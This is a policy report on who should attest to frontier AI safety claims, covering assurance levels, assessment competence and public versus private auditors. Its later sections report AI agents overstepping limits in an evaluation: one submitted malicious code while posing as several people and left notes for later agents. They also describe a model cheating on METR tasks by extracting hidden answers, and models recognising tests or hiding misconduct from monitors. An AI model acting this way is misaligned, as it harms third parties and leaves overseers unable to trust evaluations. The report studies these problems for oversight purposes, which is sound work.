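# Who should attest to what about frontier AI: state bodies and private auditors

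## Attestations, the claims they cover and the bodies that issue them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make public claims about the safety of their models. They usually release a new model with a system card, a report on its abilities, its risks and the tests the company ran. Most of the large developers have also published a safety framework, a set of rules for measuring and limiting severe risks from their models.

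In older industries, someone other than the maker checks and attests to claims of this kind. US federal inspectors examine meat, and private accountants audit company accounts under rules that public authorities set and enforce. Frontier AI has no settled arrangement yet, and it is still an open question which claims a government body should certify, which a private auditor may attest to, and which nobody should certify for now.

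Who should attest depends on exactly what the developer has claimed. For example, a developer might state that its new model cannot help someone with no laboratory training make a pathogen.

### From a test to a certificate

The developer's first piece of evidence will probably be an evaluation, a test of the model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. Testers might ask the model several hundred questions about growing viruses, or give untrained volunteers a laboratory task and let half of them use the model. Both methods produce a measurement. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), an introduction to the field from the US standards agency NIST, states that a test can serve as the basis for an attestation but does not include one. If the model answers 31% of the questions correctly, somebody still has to decide whether that score counts as "cannot help" and put their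 name to the decision.

An attestation is a signed statement in which a named body declares that it has checked a stated claim against a stated criterion. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, gives a similar definition, which requires a decision that the evidence shows specified requirements have been met. The requirements must therefore exist before anyone can attest that they have been met. ISO/IEC also warn that the assurance in such a statement carries no legal guarantee of its own.

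Certification is an attestation that something meets a standard, usually with a certificate that others may rely on. ISO/IEC use the word only for attestations by third parties and call a supplier's own attestation a declaration. An audit, which can lead to either, is a systematic examination of a company's claims or practices against a criterion, using non-public evidence. An auditor of the pathogen claim would ask for the test logs, a version of the model without its refusals, and the record of who decided that the results were good enough.

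Accreditation is a formal finding that an assessor, such as a laboratory or audit firm, is competent for a defined scope of work. It does not evaluate any particular model. A licence is a government's permission for a developer to release a model or for an assessor to practise. Under proposals for independent verification organizations, a government would license private bodies to judge developers' risk controls.

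In this report, a third party is an assessor that is neither the developer nor its customer. A consultant who runs tests under the developer's control does not qualify, and ISO/IEC count such work as the developer's own. ISO/IEC also class government purchasing offices and consumer-protection regulators as second parties, along with a product's users. This report counts those regulators as third parties, but it treats a ministry that both buys and tests a model as a customer.

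### Why the developer's own report does not suffice

NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a study by the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, concluded that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, because entities that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. There is still a decent case for self-assessment, since NTIA also found that companies' internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones and noted that insiders have better access to the relevant material.

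The company in the example has a conflict of interest because it must decide whether its model helps novices make pathogens, and it loses sales if the answer is yes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety teams come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. The paper compares this with aviation. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the US regulator had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns.

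Publishing the evidence would let readers check many claims, but mostly not the pathogen claim. To check that test, a reader would need the questions and the answer key, and in biology those can themselves be hazardous. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how an attacker might use a model for biological or chemical weapons for this reason. Publishing trade secrets or details of security arrangements can also cause harm, though less dramatically. NTIA also records an industry concern that compulsory publication of internal assessments would make them less candid. The remaining option is for an outsider to examine the evidence without publishing it.

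Many industries accept a supplier's own declaration. According to Carnahan and Phelps, the usual conditions are that the consequences of a false declaration are low, suitable penalties exist for placing bad products on the market, or such products can be removed. The consequences of a false pathogen claim are clearly not low. The developer can remove a model while running it on its own servers, but removal is practically impossible once it has released the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model.

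An outsider's signature isn't valuable in itself. Slides from NIST say that an independent assessor has no interest in the sale but does have a financial interest in the assessment. The measurements are also hard to get right, whoever makes them. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge because evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to measure. If a test is invalid, an outsider who signs for it raises public confidence in the test without improving it.

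### Seven kinds of claim

The claim that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it has the knowledge but refuses to share it, or that it would share it but filters around the model block the answer. A tester checks the first reading with the safeguards switched off and the last with them switched on, so a result on one is little evidence for the other. All three readings also depend on further claims, such as that the tested model is the one on sale.

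The following table sorts developers' claims into seven kinds. The shelf lives are estimates that draw on the audit schedules proposed by Brundage and colleagues. They suggest yearly or half-yearly audits for slow-moving matters such as governance and security, a new review at each release, and continuous monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

| Kind of claim, with an example | Object | Criterion | Evidence | Shelf life |
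| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity and computing power: "The model we tested is the one we sell, and we trained it with this much computing power" | A model version, a training run | Agreement between the statement and the record | Statistical signatures of the model, training logs, computing records | Permanent for a past training run; until the next update for the match with the product |
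| Compliance: "We ran every biological test that our safety framework requires" | The company's conduct | The text of the framework | Release checklists, decision records, staff interviews | Permanent for that release; no guide to the next |
| Information security: "An intruder could not copy the model's weights" | Networks, data centres, staff access | A security standard, or a named class of attacker | Penetration tests, review of controls | Six months to a year; less after a breach or a major change |
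| Capability: "Even without safeguards, the model gives a novice no real help" | The model with safeguards off | A threshold of help, fixed in advance | Question sets, trials with novices, probing by experts | Until further training, new tools or better ways of prompting |
| Behaviour: "The model refuses such requests, and does not underperform on purpose in tests" | The model as configured for users | A stated rate of refusal or misconduct | Test conversations, reasoning traces, monitoring of real use | Until the model, its instructions or its tools change, which can be days |
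| Strength of safeguards: "A determined user cannot get round our filters" | The whole product, including filters and account checks | A stated attacker, effort and success rate | Adversarial testing | Until a filter changes or somebody finds a new attack |
| Adequacy: "If we follow our framework, the risk of an engineered outbreak stays acceptably low" | The framework and the company as a whole | A level of acceptable risk, which somebody has to set | All of the above, with an argument that connects it to the risk | Until any premise of the argument fails |

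The claims in the rows differ most in how far facts alone can settle them. ISO/IEC distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a claim is true, and applies to events that have already happened or results already obtained. Validation confirms that a claim is plausible for an intended future use. An auditor can verify that a company ran a certain test in March and that the model scored 31%. The claim that a model "cannot help a novice" is a prediction about every future user and every future way of asking, so no finite set of tests can verify it. A tester can honestly report only that competent people tried for a given number of weeks, with a given level of access, and did not succeed.

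A claim of adequacy also involves a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Two experts could agree on the facts, and on the yearly probability that the model contributes to an outbreak, and still disagree about whether that probability is acceptable. More testing would not settle the matter, because they disagree about how much risk other people should bear. Somebody with the standing to do so has to set the level. Brundage and colleagues observe that current regulation contains few substantive standards, and that companies generally must have a safety policy but it need not meet detailed criteria. They also find no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI.

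Claims in some of the other rows mix fact and judgment. An auditor checking compliance has to judge what is appropriate if the company's framework commits it to "appropriate" safeguards. Security claims depend on a decision about which attackers to consider. In such cases an assessor can usually split the claim and attest to the factual part.

Separating the question of whether a system's controls and performance are as claimed from the question of whether its risks have been sufficiently mitigated is worth the trouble, because audits easily combine them. NTIA lists both among the questions for a single audit. It also reports a commenter's advice that, if auditors are to be liable for false assurance, their questions should be as close as possible to yes or no. The question about controls can take that form, but the question about risks can do so only after somebody has defined "sufficient".

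A true attestation can also mislead by covering less than readers assume. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a company as if it stood for the whole. For example, an auditor might correctly attest that the flagship product refuses questions about pathogens while the company's researchers use an internal version with no filters. An attestation that was accurate when issued may also no longer hold a week later if the developer has connected the model to a new search tool.

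### The bodies that might sign

Three state bodies come up repeatedly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests frontier models for the US government. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, does similar work. Both have tested models before release, largely by voluntary agreement with developers, and Brundage and colleagues say these tests found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator that supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

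Private assessors include METR, a non-profit in California that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and has reviewed a developer's risk report. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in testing models for deception. Accounting firms, law firms, penetration testers and product-testing laboratories could also take part as commercial auditors. They have experience of handling confidential evidence for a fee, but few could assess the pathogen claim without hiring biologists and specialists in AI testing.

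### How much confidence an attestation carries

Two honest auditors can sign the same statement after doing very different amounts of work, so accountants name the level of assurance they give. According to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the international board that writes auditing standards, a full audit of financial statements gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not a guarantee, and a review gives limited assurance, which is lower but still adds some confidence. After an audit, the accountant usually gives a positive opinion that the accounts are sound, while a review usually leads to a statement that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise. The board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) extended assurance work beyond historical accounts, so the approach isn't limited to financial statements.

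Brundage and colleagues adapt it to AI with four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | What can still escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; selected internal documents | No glaring problem in the system examined; the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between paper and practice; any concealment |
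| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the model's internals; samples of logs; safety documents and decision records; interviews across departments | Conclusions rest mainly on evidence that the auditor gathered | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any decision | The conclusion is very likely true for the company as a whole | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
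| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Holds even if the company tries hard to cheat; fit for verifying a treaty | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

For the pathogen claim, an AAL-1 team would test the model for some weeks with its own private questions and report that it found no evidence that the model gives novices serious help. The team would probably miss a model that underperforms on purpose. An AAL-2 team would repeat a sample of the developer's own tests to see whether they ran as described, use some access to the model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance, and confirm that the audited model is the one customers get. That is a much better basis for an attestation, though the team would still assume that the company is not actively deceiving it.

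Their glossary matches AAL-2 with the accountants' reasonable assurance, but the match is loose. A financial auditor checks accounts against long-established rules, while an AI auditor at any level may have no agreed criterion for how much help from a model to a novice is too much. A higher level gives more confidence in the auditor's answer but does not supply the missing criterion.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. One possible cut-off they suggest is having produced, within the past year, a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They don't specify much beyond this. They estimate that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and higher levels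 several million dollars a year, but call these figures very uncertain.

The floor, AAL-1, is more demanding than it sounds, because in January 2026 it was also the highest level that existing practice had reached. The paper considers METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models to be among the first audits to reach it. It expects AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026, and says AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment begins soon. The paper also argues that private bodies should carry out most of the auditing, and it has co-authors at METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could end up doing that work. These co-authors know the practical obstacles better than most, but they also have some incentive to believe that the obstacles can be overcome.

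## Deciding whether a claim can be competently assessed at all

Before choosing an assessor or an assurance level, the decision-maker must determine whether anyone knows how to check the claim. Under the competence principle, a certifying body should attest only to what it can competently assess. Two prominent US proposals from 2026 would require attestations that probably nobody can competently give today, although few people would dispute the principle in the abstract.

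### Where the principle comes from

Certifiers in older industries have to state in advance what they are competent to do. Under ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, a laboratory or certifier applying for accreditation must define the scope it wants, including any limits of its capability. ISO/IEC (2017) also require the accreditor to publish information about the bodies it accredits, including the dates and scopes of any suspensions and withdrawals. A customer can therefore find out that a laboratory is accredited for drinking water but not for asbestos. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17011*, a summary by a US accreditation body, lists requirements for accreditors' own competence, consistent operation and impartiality. ISO/IEC 17065, the companion standard for bodies that certify products, goes further and requires a certifier to decline a job if it lacks any competence or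 capability the job needs.

Accountants run a similar check before they accept work under ISAE 3000, the standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts. According to a practitioners' guide by ciferi, the subject matter must be identifiable and capable of consistent evaluation, the criteria must be suitable and available to the report's users, and the accountant must be able to get sufficient appropriate evidence. The accountant also needs competence in both the subject and assurance work. *SAAEPS 1* (2018), from South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, covers the newer field of sustainability reporting and gives guidance on deciding whether a report meets some of these preconditions and on documenting the decision.

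An accountant may also discover partway through the work that the evidence is insufficient. The IAASB then allows a qualified conclusion, which states a reservation. If a reservation would not be enough for the report's users, the accountant must decline to give a conclusion or, where the law permits, resign.

The EU AI Act imposes comparable duties on notified bodies, the independent organisations that check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. A body applying for this status must describe the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess. It needs permanent staff with experience of those systems and enough in-house expertise to judge a subcontractor's work. Notified bodies don't assess general-purpose models, which the AI Office supervises, so these duties offer a precedent for frontier AI audits but don't apply to them.

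### Four tests

Under these rules, a claim can be competently assessed only if it has a clear criterion, there is a valid method for measuring against that criterion, the assessor can get enough access, and the team has the necessary skill.

For the claim that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, the criterion might be that volunteers with the model complete a set of laboratory steps at most five percentage points more often than volunteers without it. Somebody has to set this threshold before seeing any results. Agreeing on such definitions can take years. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses a blueprint for federal legislation that OpenAI published in June 2026. Khan, who writes for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, found that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability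 all depend on the term. Khan cites as a warning the 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still lacked a settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

A method is valid if it measures what the claim is about and two competent teams would get similar answers from it. A set of virology questions gives repeatable scores but may not predict well what someone can do in a laboratory. Khan finds no agreed method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of AI), or even abilities in cyberattack and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Khan concludes more broadly that the blueprint's evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits all rely on methods that do not yet exist. This is one analyst's reading of one company's proposal, and it slightly overstates the case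 for cyber abilities, which several bodies measure regularly. But Khan is right that there are no agreed methods, and an attestation needs agreement more than a research paper does.

The IAASB distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality. An auditor who receives 10,000 test conversations chosen by the developer has a lot of evidence, but most of it is weak. For the pathogen claim, direct access to a version of the model without its refusals would provide much better evidence.

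The IAASB distinguishes expertise in the subject from skill in gathering and weighing evidence, and it lets the accountant bring in outside experts on the subject. A team with both may be hard to find, since Khan thinks hardly any third parties are currently qualified to audit frontier AI.

No assessor, public or private, can competently assess a claim that fails the criterion or method test, so nobody should certify it yet. The other two tests, access and skill, depend on the assessor, and a law, a larger budget or a different choice of assessor can often fix a failure.

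### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives dangerous help in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. This is a clear criterion, and the obvious way to test it is to make many attempts and count the failures. An assessor can use statistics to calculate the minimum number of attempts needed.

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that solution is close to 3/n when p is small. After n clean trials, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

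Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. A single failure raises the second number to roughly 4,700. That many trials is manageable for short questions that a computer can grade, expensive for tasks on which an AI agent works for hours, and unattainable with human volunteers. Even a successful result may be less reassuring than it seems, because a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 failures in a million attempts.

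The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester writes 100 questions and rewords each of them 30 times, and the model treats all versions of a question alike, the 3,000 trials count as only 100 and the bound is 3%. The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure, and if the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles. Most importantly, the trials have to resemble the use that the claim is about. An attacker searches for a prompt that works and then reuses it, rather than picking prompts at random. The 3/n rule can therefore support a claim about how often a model misbehaves with ordinary users, but not one about whether a determined attacker will get through.

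### The 122 runs of July 2026

An exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that a failure rate can mean little outside the test that produced it. AISI had seven models attempt challenges on two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent has to find, for instance, a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. The gravest involved an open-source project, to which an agent submitted malicious code while posing as several different people to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

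Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. The table splits the figure by model. AISI attributes both actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to a single run, which leaves nine affected runs for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The intervals use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, and treat the runs as independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
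| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11 to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5 to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5 to 14.4% |

The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of models. It would have been about 21% with Mythos 5 alone and just over 1% without it. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence, since they averaged about nine runs each. Even if all 122 runs had been clean, the 3/n rule would have supported only the claim that the rate was below about 2.5%.

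The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had set up there. Later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions arose mainly from one sustained line of activity. The intervals therefore understate the uncertainty, though it is hard to say by how much.

Even a precise figure would not carry over to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the task only by going beyond its scope, though some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. Ordinary users mostly don't ask for network intrusions, and they get the model with its filters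 on, so the rate in ordinary use is probably far lower. But the exercise included no runs with the filters on, so it offers no basis for a number. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

AISI can still usefully attest that the behaviour occurred, because one well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that a model never does such things.

The episode also bears on the test of skill, since a body can be very good at drawing out a model's abilities and still have gaps in running the tests safely. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. It has since announced such monitoring, along with tighter controls on internet access, and intends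 to have METR review the incident.

### A measurement that METR would not vouch for

A month before AISI's exercise, METR had tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can handle. It uses the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work by a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR had a settled method, more experience with this measurement than anyone else, and decent access, including to a version of the model without its safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning text.

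The model cheated. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task had ruled out, and did so more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) worked out the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
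| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR called none of these a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. An assessor under pressure to deliver a figure could have published 11.3 hours, which followed from METR's standard rule, and few readers would have objected. Seven months earlier, METR had given a usable range of 75 to 350 minutes for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A method that passes the validity test for one model can fail it for a later one, so an assessor's accredited scope would need to follow such changes closely.

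The problem is partly one of definition. A model that finds the answer key has shown some ability, but not the one the task was meant to measure. More runs would narrow each interval but would not show which row of the table to use.

After declining, METR still judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, that it would not make fully automated AI research possible, and that it did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence is weaker than a direct measurement, but the claim is also much easier to support. If the threshold is far enough away, an assessor can say that a model falls short of it without knowing exactly how capable the model is.

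OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Models that recognise tests

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, an assumption that is getting harder to defend. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model can often distinguish evaluations from real use, even when its written reasoning does not mention the distinction. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

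If a model recognises a test 90% of the time and always behaves well when it does, only about 300 of 3,000 clean trials show how it acts when it believes the situation is real. The 3/n rule then bounds its failure rate in such situations at 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000. If it recognises 99% of tests, only about 30 trials count and the bound is about 1 in 10. The tester seldom knows the recognition rate, so can't say which bound applies. More trials of the same kind don't solve this problem, and they add nothing if the model recognises every test.

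The test could also overstate the danger, because an agent that thinks it is playing a game may do things it would not do to people it believed were real. AISI is not sure when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or to what extent they believed the scenario was fictional.

Capability claims are also less reliable if a model can recognise a test, because it could underperform on purpose. But if the model completes a dangerous task, the assessor learns that it can do so, whatever the model believed about the situation. Attestations are therefore weaker when they rest on a model not doing something.

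METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt, because a developer that catches clumsy cheating would probably also catch more serious misbehaviour. METR might worry more if later models showed much less misconduct, because those models might have learned to hide it. A certificate that required a clean test record would pressure developers to train away the visible signs of misconduct, even if the underlying tendency remained. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, so that the model has less reason to conceal its intentions.

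For now the problem is probably one of degree. Anthropic did not think that recognition had distorted its results much, and thezvi agreed, but only for the time being. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes gathering other kinds of evidence by studying incidents inside the company, including whether training may have suppressed signs of something worse, and by asking whether the company's own agents could do serious harm unnoticed. An assessor can't do this in a few weeks with outside access to a finished model. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitoring, because finding out takes deep access to internal systems.

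### Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Obernolte, contains the hardest claim to assess in any current proposal. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether their precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these levels as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon.

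An assessor could not apply this criterion without first making several political choices. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and the catastrophe in question would kill 10,000 people. At an assumed $10 million per life, the loss is $100 billion. If the assessor compares expected values, which is one natural reading of the bill, the model passes as long as the yearly probability of the catastrophe stays below 20%. Few people would call that acceptable. If the catastrophe is instead a pandemic with 10 million deaths, the limit falls to 0.02%. No test of the model can settle which of the two catastrophes to consider. Under either assumption, doubling the model's benefits would double the risk it is allowed to carry.

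The bill also leaves open whose benefits count, and whether the comparison is with no model at all or with a competitor's model that would be on sale anyway. The people who gain from a model may not be the people who might die because of it, and a single total does not show how the benefits and risks are divided between them.

There is also no method for making this assessment. To apply the pandemic limit, the assessor would have to distinguish a yearly probability of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 10,000 for an event that has never happened, involving a technology that changes every few months. Experts' estimates may be useful, but two competent teams could easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

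A frontier model has no single intended use, and nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe. These facts weaken the best argument for the standard, which is that drug regulators weigh benefits against risks all the time. Drug regulators judge a drug for a particular disease, using trials that measure benefits and side effects in the same patients, and a public agency takes responsibility for the final judgment. The bill would also leave much of the judgment to the assessors. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and an Under Secretary of Commerce would have to find every element of that plan adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. In making that finding, a state body would itself be vouching for adequacy, which is what is in doubt.

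The bill reflects the competence principle. Each report would have to describe any limitations on the IVO's ability to assess the developer's framework, and a senior officer of the IVO would have to certify that it was qualified for the work. But the report would also have to contain a detailed assessment of adequacy, and once the developer had replied, the IVO would have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the corrective actions were enough. The required contents do not include an option to decline to reach a conclusion. Regulations under the bill could add one, which would be an easy improvement.

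Another provision of the same bill does much better on the four tests. It would require a yearly audit of whether a developer has substantially complied with its own framework. The criterion is a written document, the evidence is in the company's records, and the bill would give the auditor access to them.

### If nobody certifies

If an assessor refuses to certify a model, the developer will usually release it anyway, leaving the public with only the developer's own report. The developer may also hire a less cautious assessor. Khan warns that OpenAI's blueprint could create a similar gap in the law. The blueprint would have Congress override state laws on frontier safety, such as California's SB 53, which is already in force. If Congress did so before the federal evaluation methods existed, the state rules would be gone and the federal ones could not yet work.

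The objection is strong against an assessor that walks away and publishes nothing, but much weaker against one that answers a narrower question. For the pathogen claim, an assessor could report that five virologists spent six weeks with an unfiltered version of the model and did not obtain usable instructions for any of 40 listed steps. It could confirm that the developer ran every test its framework requires, and that the model scored 31%. It could also give a qualified opinion, with a stated exception for whatever it could not examine. A regulator can use all of these, although none of them amounts to a finding that the model is safe.

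Anthropic had argued that its models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR (2026) asked whether Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion, a narrower question than how large the risk was, and found that it did not. This finding was more informative than a certificate would have been, and an assessor can reach it without any agreed level of acceptable risk because it concerns an argument and the evidence for it.

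A claim can be too narrow to be worth attesting. The IAASB requires even limited assurance to raise users' confidence by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential. A true statement that the model refused 50 requests on one day would fail this requirement. If every version of the claim is either trivial or unprovable, the assessor should decline to assess it.

Somebody still has to decide whether the model goes on sale, and that decision doesn't require a certificate. A minister or regulator can restrict a model because the evidence is inconclusive, or allow it and accept responsibility for the risk. The default when evaluators run out of time matters a great deal. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model without penalty if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. Khan would prefer a time-limited extension. If a missed deadline counts as permission,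 an evaluator that needs more time has the same effect as one that approves, and it will feel some pressure to sign whatever findings it has.

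## Choosing between a public and a private assessor

Even if a claim has a clear criterion and a valid method, a lawmaker has to decide who checks it. Other industries mostly divide the work between government agencies and private auditors, and both can have a part in a single audit. Public debate tends to treat the decision as one choice between the two.

### Nine industries compared

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared auditing in nine industries, eight in the US and one, large online platforms, in the EU. They split each audit into three steps, which are developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For devices that emit radio signals, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

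To explain such differences, Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven conditions. Four of these make up what they call criticality: how badly outsiders could be hurt, how uncertain the risk is, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The others are public attention, market concentration and the rarity of the necessary skills. The proxies are rough, such as the number of Google News results for public attention and the length of the relevant ISO standards, which helps to measure uncertainty.

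The table gives the average scores and the paper's figures for auditing staff at the public body. The scaled figures adjust for the size of each industry relative to AI.

| Industry | Average score | Public auditing staff | Staff scaled to the AI industry | The public body's access to information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 | On demand |
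| Aviation | 2.4 | 1,800 | 600 to 900 | On demand |
| Medical devices and software | 2.3 | 1,200 | 100 to 200 | On demand |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | Under 30 | 250 to 400 | On suspicion |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.9 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Financial securities | 1.5 | 30 | Under 30 | Limited |
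| Company accounts | 1.4 | Under 30 | Under 30 | On suspicion |
| Radio devices | 1.4 | Under 30 | Under 30 | Limited |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.9 | | | |

Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality and market concentration were high. Concentration matters because an agency can inspect a few dozen nuclear plants itself but can't inspect every new wireless router. From this pattern Stein and colleagues derive a three-step logic:

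1. **Criticality.** If the harm could be severe or is poorly understood, if claims are costly to verify, or if the information is sensitive, the assessor must be independent of the company. That means a public body, or a private auditor whom a public body appoints. An auditor whom the company picks will do only if people understand the risks well and the test follows a standard procedure.
2. **Efficiency.** The next consideration is who has the staff, skill and access, or could build them at reasonable cost. A large volume of audits with little sensitive information favours private firms.
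3. **Suitable auditors.** The policymaker then matches these needs to a type of auditor. Public bodies can demand access but are slow to expand. Auditors whom the company selects are flexible and skilled, but have a reason to be lenient if they want the next contract. The company's internal auditors know the product best and are the least independent.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their study describes who audits but doesn't assess how well they do it. They assume that a regime works if the auditor's characteristics fit the conditions in the industry. Nine cases can't really test that assumption, especially since political history also shaped the regimes and some industries may have ended up with the wrong auditor.

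The scores also give AI a range that covers almost the whole scale, from just above financial securities to above nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who thinks AI's risks are modest could therefore use the same logic to justify a mostly private regime. The recommendations for AI depend on how the authors assess the risks, and they make their main recommendation conditional on policymakers sharing that assessment.

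### What the logic gives to the state

Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in model evaluations that concern critical risks, involve sensitive information and need more than ordinary access. They distinguish black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box tests, which examine its internal workings, with gray-box tests in between. To test the claim that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, a team might search the model's internals for hidden knowledge of virology. That team should come from the state or be appointed by it. A private firm that runs a standard set of virology questions through the ordinary interface does not need a state appointment.

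One proposal is for officials, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the developer to form a single team for the hardest evaluations. The developer's staff would help get the model to perform at its best, but they would have to leave the room before anyone judged the results.

Governance audits, most security audits and benchmark tests would go to a private market under public oversight, because their methods are more mature and a leak would usually do the public little harm. An audit of whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model's weights is probably an exception.

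Stein and colleagues estimate that a country the size of the US needs hundreds of auditing staff in the public body, based on scaling the staff of other regulators to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. Some of the adjustments are large: the 40 people who work on nuclear cybersecurity become at least 1,250, while the 1,200 who work on medical devices become 200 or fewer. Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of audits, as they concede, because a developer can double its sales without releasing more models.

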